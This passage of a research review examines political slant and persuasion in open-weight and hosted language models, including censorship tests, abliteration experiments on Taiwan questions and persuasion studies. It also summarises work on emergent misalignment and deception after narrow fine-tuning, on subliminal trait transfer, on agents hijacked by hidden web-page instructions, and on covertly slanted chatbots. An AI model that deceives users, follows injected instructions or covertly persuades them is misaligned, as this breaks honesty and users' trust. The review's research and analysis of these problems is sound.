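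On politics more generally, Ko cites a study by Peng and colleagues of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East. Most leaned left or centre-left, and neither a model's size nor whether its weights were open strongly predicted its behaviour. On this evidence, switching from a typical hosted model to a typical open-weight one is unlikely to remove the political lean.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that three open-weight DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives them as 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The article adds that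 the pattern appears to be built into the model, because the weights ran locally.

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, with a larger set of questions. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker who download the same file could get quite different amounts of slant. Ko found the reverse for some Chinese models, which did worse in English. Ko suspects that their makers were targeting foreign readers, but ten questions per language is weak evidence of intent.

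CAISI is also an interested party. It works for a government that wants American models to win, and its announcement about DeepSeek quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Its results on slant also need updating, because its evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro reported on capability and cost but not on political narratives (CAISI, 2026).

### Running the same weights both ways

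Researchers can separate the model's biases from the service's by putting the same questions to an open-weight model run locally without a system prompt and to the version its maker hosts. If only the hosted version gives a slanted answer, the slant comes from the service. If both do, it is probably in the weights. Outsiders cannot run this test on closed models, where Lin calls the boundary between weights and filters opaque.

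A provider may host a newer version of the model than the one it published, or store the weights at a different precision. The company's public chatbot may also have instructions and filters that its interface for software developers lacks, so a full comparison would test the chatbot, the developer interface and the local copy. The wording of a model's answers is also partly random, so a tester has to ask each question many times.

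CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how to test the local half of this comparison. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled. It used a reduced-precision version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced two of the developer's published test scores to check its setup. But it did not test Z.ai's own service, which it says could give different results, especially for safeguards. It also didn't test for political slant, so there are no local results to compare with Quelle's results for the hosted GLM 5.2.

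Naseh and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, using QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked a local copy all 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused only 13. They found the same model significantly stricter on its official website but give no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also counted only clear refusals by the local copy, which may have given slanted answers to some of the other questions.

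Even with these gaps, QwQ and R1 differ notably in where their restrictions come from. Both are reasoning models from Chinese companies, but most of QwQ's refusals seem to come from the website, while R1's censorship is in the weights. The control view is therefore mostly right about QwQ, and the data-only view is mostly right about R1. Someone choosing between them could not have worked this out from their country of origin or from knowing that both were free to download.

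Using a different host is a partial substitute for running a model at home. The researchers used Microsoft's Azure service to test DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored 13.4% of the questions that R1 had censored. DeepSeek's website was not involved, so these answers probably reflect the model's weights, although Microsoft's service could also have affected them. The large difference between V3 and R1 suggests much of R1's censorship came from later training.

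### What web search and tools bring back

When a local model searches the web, the application gives it text from the results along with the user's question. This can weaken a restriction in the model. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) argues that open models connected to current web results let people find information on censored topics, even where the only available search engines are censored. This could happen because, as R1's behaviour suggests, a model that gives a stock answer to a direct question about Tiananmen may still summarise an article about it accurately. However, Naseh and colleagues supplied the articles themselves, and a live search might not find them.

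Search can also introduce a slant that the model didn't have. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested eleven chatbots in English and Mandarin and concluded that Mandarin speakers were far more likely than English speakers to encounter Chinese false claims. NewsGuard attributes this to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on, because state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin-language websites. The tested chatbots were hosted, but a local model that searches in Mandarin would draw on many of the same websites.

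Some publishers may be writing articles for AI models to pick up. Quelle and colleagues describe the Moscow-based Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles across some 150 web domains in 2024. Some researchers think its purpose was to contaminate AI training data and chatbot answers. A local model could find one of these sites in a search and paraphrase its claims to a user who might never visit the site.

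A web page can also contain instructions meant for the model. A shop could hide a line on its website telling any AI system that reads the page to recommend its mattress over all others. If the model obeys, the shop has influenced the user in much the same way as a provider's hidden system prompt would. Testers call this hijacking and usually study it in agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. In 2025 tests, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such malicious instructions.

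Newer open-weight models can be much harder to hijack. In July 2026 CAISI reported that none of the publicly available attacks it hid in emails, calendar events or documents had worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones. But GLM-5.2 is far larger than any model that runs on a laptop, so its results may not apply to the small models most people use at home.

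## What uncensored and fine-tuned versions change

Users who dislike a downloaded model's limits can look for an uncensored version. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko argues that people choose these versions partly because they assume a model that no longer refuses is also free of political censorship. That assumption is mostly wrong for the models researchers have tested. Removing refusals can leave a model's slant almost unchanged, and it can also alter behaviour unrelated to refusing.

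### Why a slant can survive the edit

A model updates long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it chooses each token. In many chat models, one pattern in these numbers is much stronger when the model is about to refuse. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model produces little or none of this pattern. The edit adds no training examples, so it can't teach the model anything about a subject it used to avoid.

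The lists contain thousands of numbers, but an example with two shows why a slant can survive abliteration. Suppose the first number measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, and the second measures how far it leans towards the Chinese government's account of events. If a question about Tiananmen Square puts the model's internal state at (4, 3), abliteration sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 3). The model now answers, but it leans towards the government's account as much as before.

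The edit leaves the lean unchanged because the two directions are at right angles. If the lean instead ran along a slanted direction, (0.6, 0.8), it would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 before the edit and 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 afterwards, so removing the refusal would also remove half the lean. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two directions. With an overlap of 0.05, the edit would reduce the lean from about 3.2 to 3.0.

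Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, measured a similar overlap in five small open-weight models, between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction that marks a topic as politically sensitive in China. The overlap was close to zero in four of the models. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, it reached 0.93 in the early layers, but only 0.16 with a broader set of political questions. These measurements support the sketch only indirectly, because a model can recognise a sensitive topic without taking a side on it.

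Frank also removed each pattern from Qwen3-8B. Without the general refusal pattern, the model still refused 35% of the politically sensitive questions and evaded another 23%. Without the political pattern, it stopped refusing but described the wrong event in 39% of its answers, sometimes Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Three other models did not confuse events this way, so how cleanly an edit works depends on how a particular model stores facts.

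A model can also stop refusing without anyone uncensoring it, and remain just as slanted. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of Frank's 16 Chinese-language questions on topics sensitive to Beijing. Two Qwen models from February 2026 refused none. The answers' average score rose from 4.83 to 5.00 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). An AI judge assigned these scores, and 16 questions are too few to establish such a small rise, but the answers clearly did not become less slanted as refusals fell.

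### Two models and their uncensored versions on Taiwan

Ko, the member of Taiwan's parliament who ran the 17-model comparison, tested the assumption more directly by comparing two models with their abliterated versions. The models were Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba. Each model differed from its abliterated version only in its weights. All four were quantised to about two bits per weight and ran on a single gaming graphics card.

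Each model judged 22 pairs of statements. Sixteen pairs set Taiwan's position on its own status against Beijing's, and three did the same for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The last three were controls on questions such as whether Japan is a country or a province of another country. Ko presented every statement in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. A program converted the Traditional characters to Simplified, so the wording stayed the same.

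Ko scored the answers with a measure called Index S. For each pair of statements, it takes the probability that the model answers yes to Taiwan's statement and subtracts the probability that it answers yes to Beijing's, averaging each over three ways of asking. Index S is the mean of these differences:

S = average over all pairs of [P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)]

A score of +1 means the model always affirms Taiwan's position and rejects Beijing's, −1 means it always does the reverse, and 0 means it treats the two positions alike.

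One pair of statements is that Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China and that it is. In Traditional Chinese, the original Qwen had a 0.68 probability of answering yes to the first and 0.92 to the second, so it tended to agree with both even though they contradict each other. Its score was the difference, 0.68 − 0.92 = −0.24. The abliterated (uncensored) Qwen scored 0.28 − 0.77 = −0.49. It moved towards Beijing's position on this pair, although its average over all the pairs moved away from it.

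The table gives Index S for the 16 pairs on Taiwan's status.

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Abliteration changed Bolt's scores by at most 0.06, while switching from Traditional to Simplified characters lowered the original's score by 0.53. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, NVIDIA's own version gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. All the models scored at least +0.92 on the controls in every script, so they had no general difficulty with Simplified Chinese. Ko suspects that the script signals where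 a text comes from. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Simplified pages that mentioned Taiwan were 3.7 times as likely as Traditional ones to contain Beijing's terms.

The edit did make Bolt more likely to say yes. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it called Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and the probability that it called Taiwan part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Index S largely cancels this out, but the effect can still mislead someone who asks a single question. In Ko's pilot, which asked each question once, the abliterated Bolt switched to yes on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The full test showed that the original had been close to undecided and that the edited version agreed more often with everything, so the switch was not the hidden bias it had appeared to be.

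Abliteration changed Qwen more. Its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34, and by more on the 1989 pairs, where they went from about zero to between +0.42 and +0.67. The original refused 23 of the 27 requests for longer answers about 1989, and the abliterated version refused none. Someone who wants to know whether the army fired on civilians is therefore better off with the abliterated version. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of at least 0.77 in every script, and some of its answers used Beijing's official names for the 1989 protests as if they were the ordinary ones.

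Every model's score also rose, by 0.10 to 0.33, when Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the form its government uses, and used the full name of the People's Republic. For Bolt, the new wording had a larger effect than abliteration.

A four-sentence system prompt for the abliterated Qwen produced the largest change. The prompt described the user as being in Taiwan and the Republic of China (Taiwan) as a sovereign state, and it allowed the model to explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact. The model then scored between +0.93 and +0.97, with almost no difference between scripts. Because the prompt contained the answers to many of the questions, this result mainly shows how readily the model follows instructions. Ko expects that a prompt asserting the opposite would also work, but did not test one. The result also supports the control view, because home users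 control the system prompt, but they must first notice the slant.

People who distribute edited models could bias them deliberately. Using a technique related to abliteration, Ko moved the abliterated Bolt's score on eight new pairs by 0.04 to 0.06 towards Taiwan's position. Reversing the technique moved the score by 0.07 to 0.11 towards Beijing's. These changes are small, but a user could not tell from the word "uncensored" that anyone had made them.

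The study covers only two models, with one edited version of each. According to the description published with Bolt's edited version, the edit took only partial effect in some of the weights. Bolt had also refused just once in 243 longer answers before the edit, so there were few refusals to remove. Ko decided which statements represent Taiwan's position, and acknowledges that this is a political choice. That choice affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between an original model and its edited version, since both judged the same statements. An AI assistant wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Ko's direction.

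### More optimism and fewer words of doubt

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects of abliteration in a task that gives a model nothing to refuse. The original and abliterated versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model each played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a company's shares would rise or fall in the coming week. All four models read the same briefings and judged 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange five times each in each of 18 weeks, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. The two originals never refused, so any difference between them and the abliterated versions was a side effect.

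The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise in share prices 12.2 percentage points more often than the original did, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Prices rose overall during the period, but the abliterated models also predicted rises more often than the originals in the weeks when the market fell. None of the four models predicted prices better than chance.

For each decision, the model also had to write a sentence arguing against its own bet. In these sentences, the edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty". The rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Both used more phrases like "although" and "despite". The models' average reported confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen. It fell by only 0.008 in Gemma, but the share of Gemma's decisions with a stated confidence of 0.6 or less grew from 16% to 30%.

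Fewer words of doubt could make a model more persuasive, because such words prompt people to check an answer. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A model could answer that the restaurant may do well but he risks losing everything, or that it should do well, although the rent is high. Both answers mention a drawback, but the second gives him less reason to hesitate. Nobody has tested this effect with these models. Fafuła measured only what the models wrote, not how their answers affected people's choices.

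The optimism result is the firmest, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before running the experiment. The list of doubt words came afterwards, so that finding needs repeating. Both edited models came from the same maker, and both worked in Polish in a single role. Fafuła adds that the optimism may be part of a more general positivity. Bolt's increased readiness to say yes would fit this, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

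Fafuła also found that a file distributed with a model can distort a comparison. Software uses a chat template to arrange instructions and messages into the format a model expects. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that added stray brackets and symbols to the system prompt. Fafuła noticed this by checking the text that reached the model, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original's template. In an earlier trial, the two versions had been quantised with different tools, and the main finding did not fully hold up in a cleaner test. Someone comparing two downloads at home could easily blame the edit for a difference caused by the template or the quantisation.

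Abliteration can affect truthfulness too. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that it changed most of a model's scores on general tests by a point at most, but lowered its score by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the same study, though, abliteration made summaries of criminal cases more faithful. The original model toned down 12.3% of them, sometimes leaving out crucial details of the offence, while the abliterated version toned down 3.7%.

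### Narrow training with wide effects

Many community versions come from fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. They asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The team first reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

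The insecure code alone did not cause the wider misalignment, which did not appear when the researchers used the same code but had the user in each example ask for it, say for a class on security. They suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, since an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code might also harm them in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds some evidence for this. Before any fine-tuning, the model contained a pattern linked to this sort of character. Blocking the pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

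Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned only to stop refusing. These complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't seem to make it hostile to its user. The danger is greater if the training examples also include bad advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

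To find out how much this depends on the model, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow sets of examples. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training material. Their score expresses the increase in a behaviour as a share of the room left for it to grow:

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

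If a model deceived people in 50% of tests before training and 75% afterwards, it would score 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. Gemma-3-4B, small enough for most laptops, scored 0.217, close to the 0.220 of a version three times as large. Choosing a small model therefore doesn't protect users by itself. Earlier work that Betley and colleagues cite found more misalignment in larger models, so the effect of size isn't settled.

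The kinds of behaviour that changed matter more for persuasion than the averages do. Deception increased in every model, though only trivially in Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Sycophancy hardly changed in Gemma-3-4B but rose substantially in Ministral, with a score of 0.438. The standard set of eight questions can miss such changes. Averaged over the models, it showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on Domingues and colleagues' scale.

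These scores are tentative, partly because the researchers trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its result. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted only because the training method left much of its unusual internal structure unchanged.

Most hobbyists don't set out to teach a model bad advice, and a small amount of it may not cause broad misalignment. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues describe, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, and a small amount of further training on harmless examples reduced it. But well-intentioned training can also have side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. Their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks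 that included medical advice and conspiracy theories. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm a user's false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

This may be the more relevant risk for someone who downloads a version made for companionship or role-play. None of these five models had been trained to persuade. The friendlier model might agree with a lonely user who wrongly believes that her sister has turned the family against her.

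### Traits inherited from another model

The examples used in fine-tuning often come from another model, called the teacher. The model trained on them, called the student, can pick up the teacher's visible habits, as the distilled Qwen model did with R1's stock answers about Taiwan. It can sometimes also pick up traits that aren't visible in the examples.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, then trained a student model on the numbers alone. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment also transferred. The researchers had a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code produce lists of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student trained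 on the rest gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. When the teacher instead supplied correct, carefully filtered solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

The effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning, appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same weights or closely matched ones. Their mathematical explanation starts with a teacher and student that are identical copies of a model. The teacher takes a small training step towards some goal, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher. Even if the student trains on unrelated material, its step can't point away from the teacher's, and it almost always moves the student at least slightly towards the same goal. Real fine-tuning involves many steps, so this doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer.

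The transfer seems fragile in open-weight models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on without changing the original weights. The add-on had to be the right size, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After one training run, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

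A home user could still meet these conditions by accident. LoRA is popular because it trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, and many people keep the default system prompt. But researchers have mostly tested simple traits, such as a favourite animal. Nature Asia's summary of Cloud's study notes that more complex traits need further research, and political lean still needs to be tested. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's own, which would make an inherited lean harder to predict.

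If a model did pick up a lean this way, reading its training examples would not reveal it. Knowing which model wrote them would be more useful. NVIDIA publishes some of this information for Bolt, whose training data includes material written by Chinese models. Ko does not claim that this material caused Bolt's answers in Simplified Chinese. Hidden transfer is unlikely to be the cause, because Bolt was not built from those models' weights. A more likely source is ordinary text about Taiwan, which a reader could recognise as slanted.

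## How much a model can move its user

How much a model's slant matters depends partly on how far the model can move its users' opinions. In most experiments on this, people rate how much they agree with a statement, talk with a model told to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. The effect is how much further their ratings shift toward that side than those of a comparison group who had no such conversation.

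Large hosted models persuade people in these experiments, so the first question is whether a model small enough to run on a laptop can too.

### Whether a laptop model can persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The models ranged from one with half a billion weights, which would run on almost any computer, to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

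Each tenfold increase in scale added 1.59 points to a model's effect. Scale here means the computation that went into a model's first round of training, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of weights. As a formula:

extra effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more computation)

Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, comes in a version with 8 billion weights and one with 405 billion. The larger version took about 50 times as much computation to train, so by the formula it should move people about 2.7 points more (1.59 × 1.7). The small version, with no training in persuasion, moved people by about 6 points. Someone who switched from the large version to the small one would therefore avoid perhaps a third of the effect.

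File size is an imperfect guide even to training computation. Training Llama 3 8B took about twice as much computation as training Qwen1.5-14B, although it has little more than half as many weights, because Meta trained it on nearly four times as much text. A small model trained for a long time can rank quite high on this measure.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no reliable link between scale and persuasion among models that companies had post-trained themselves. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, which is more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. A downloaded model therefore comes with whatever persuasive skill its maker trained into it, intentionally or not.

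In an earlier study, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, some of the same researchers (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used written messages of about 200 words instead of conversations. They had 24 models write the messages and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 points. The researchers estimated that a model had to be about 2.2 times as large to move readers one more point, so growing from 3 billion weights to 6.6 billion increased persuasion by as much as growing from 300 billion to 660 billion. Models with 7 to 13 billion weights were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were among the leading models at the time.

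The 2024 study also suggests that larger models were more persuasive because the smallest ones often wrote garbled text, drifted off the subject or failed to argue for the right side. After adjustment for these failures, size no longer made a significant difference. A current laptop model can write 200 coherent words on a set subject, so it has probably overcome most of this disadvantage for short messages.

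### Making a small model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) also tested ways to make models more persuasive. In the method that worked, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, called a reward model, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. In the version of the study published in *Science*, this method added 2.32 points to a base of 7.3, averaged over the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Fine-tuning the models on the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

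The reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Kobi Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that fine-tuning can make "very small, widely-available models" as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems".

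The reward model that scored draft replies was a version of GPT-4o, which nobody can download, so a person who installs the 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop gets the 6-point persuasive effect. To reach 9 points, the application would have to send every set of drafts to a hosted reward model or run one on the laptop, an option Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. It would also have to write a dozen replies for each one it displayed, and the user would probably notice the wait.

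Training the small model itself may also make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an abliterated Llama model of 8 billion weights first on conspiracy texts and then on persuasive arguments. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state and whether to keep the penny. Each person read texts from only one source and rated their agreement before and after each text.

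| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| 8-billion model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive training as well | 0.178 |

The persuasive training therefore added 0.075. Dividing that by the typical spread between people, about 0.25, gives an effect size (d) of 0.30, which is modest. The gain was largest among people who started with low agreement and almost disappeared among those who already agreed.

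The table does not show that a trained laptop model is more persuasive than hosted ones. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text here, but in Hackenburg's experiments a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points. The Toulouse team's task or its GPT-4 texts must have differed in some way. No participants read texts from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a typical download is. The team measured opinions straight after reading. It did not register its analysis plan in advance, which it describes as an oversight.

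The result also shows that the danger can be in the model file itself, because persuasive training changes the weights, whereas a reward model has to run alongside the conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues call the training computationally accessible, and someone who publishes community versions of models could do something similar and release the model under any name.

### How today's hosted leaders compare

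Newer hosted models are highly persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people and compared them with the kind of video political campaigns use. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok models the least, though Grok models were still more persuasive than the video.

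None of the seven was a small open-weight model. Velez and colleagues provide the closest comparison of an open-weight model with a hosted one. They checked that the two models behind their covertly slanted chatbot could persuade people when openly told to. In a single conversation about universal basic income, DeepSeek V3.2 moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Both figures are uncertain enough that the true gap could be much smaller. DeepSeek V3.2 is the open-weight model, but it is far too big to run on a laptop.

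Newer models may not always be more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models after adjusting for differences in subject and format, though only a few results went into that comparison. This finding and the weak effect of scale in Hackenburg's study suggest that laptop models trail leading hosted models by less in persuasion than in coding or science. The size of the persuasion gap in December 2026 is unknown because the laptop models in these experiments are at least two years old.

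### Facts, false claims and personal details

Conversations changed minds mainly by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the user's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points.

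When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, though. Telling the largest Llama model to make things up slightly increased its false claims but did not make it more persuasive.

This matters for small models because they store fewer facts. Among models the researchers post-trained in the same way, smaller ones were less accurate. A laptop model might therefore run out of facts and be less persuasive, or it might confidently make false claims, which a reader who doesn't check can't easily tell from true ones. The advantage of using facts may also vary between models. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect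 from about 17 points to 13.

Personal details made models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the user's opinion and their explanation of it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. If that is typical, keeping personal data from a provider weakens its ability to persuade, as people who hold the control view hope, but only by about a twentieth.

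Other experiments have found larger effects. Dalmiere and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and others in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. But Dalmiere and colleagues' own personalised GPT-4 texts had no more effect than neutral ones. A service that has kept a year of someone's conversations holds far more than nine facts about them, and none of these experiments gave a model that much information.

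### Eight weeks with a hidden slant

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade and gave people a reason to listen. A model run at home normally has no such instruction. If it has a slant, it shows up incidentally while the user is trying to do something else.

The best evidence on hidden persuasion by a chatbot people already use is an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on basic income. The 3,160 participants had used the service for four weeks before the slant began. Some used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

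Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the hidden arguments, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that only 60% of people assigned to the slanted chatbot ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The overall effect is an average of those people and the 40% who saw nothing. If the effect on someone who did see a mention is *e*, then:

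0.60 × *e* + 0.40 × 0 = 0.034, so *e* = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

The zero is an assumption that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned. This would be false if, for instance, the instruction also changed the tone of answers about wages or taxes. Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation with a stricter count. They include only conversations in which the chatbot argued the side it was supposed to, look only at people who finished the last survey, and subtract the few such conversations that happened without the instruction. The resulting share is 51% instead of 60%, and the effect is 0.068.

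By either method, the effect on people who encountered the slant was less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so the slant's rarity explains only part of the difference. The hidden arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical slanted conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More exposure didn't clearly increase the effect either. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many slanted conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

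In another part of the same project, the subject did come up, because Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot before the eight weeks began. Some participants received a version with a hidden instruction to present social media favourably, and others received a version that gave both sides. The table lists this result alongside the others.

| What people experienced | Effect in standard deviations |
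|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments, averaged over everyone assigned to them | 0.034 |
| The same, per person who saw basic income mentioned | 0.057 |
| The same, by the researchers' stricter count | 0.068 |
| A paid task discussing social media with a secretly favourable chatbot | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The favourable chatbot's purpose was hidden, yet it moved people about half as far as open persuasion did. Three weeks later, an effect of 0.101 remained. A model's slant seems to move users much more when they have come to discuss the topic it is slanted on.

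Political conversations with models seem to be uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On Velez and colleagues' own service, 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. Everyday questions about money and work were more common, at 4.5%.

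### What the experiment implies for local models

Running the same weights at home would avoid the hidden instruction, but these results suggest the benefit would be small, at least when the provider discreetly raises a single political issue. A provider that argued openly could have a much larger effect, but users would notice. Even with the discreet version, people who used the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it.

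An anonymous hobbyist who publishes a free fine-tuned model has no subscribers to lose, so a reaction like this would deter them less.

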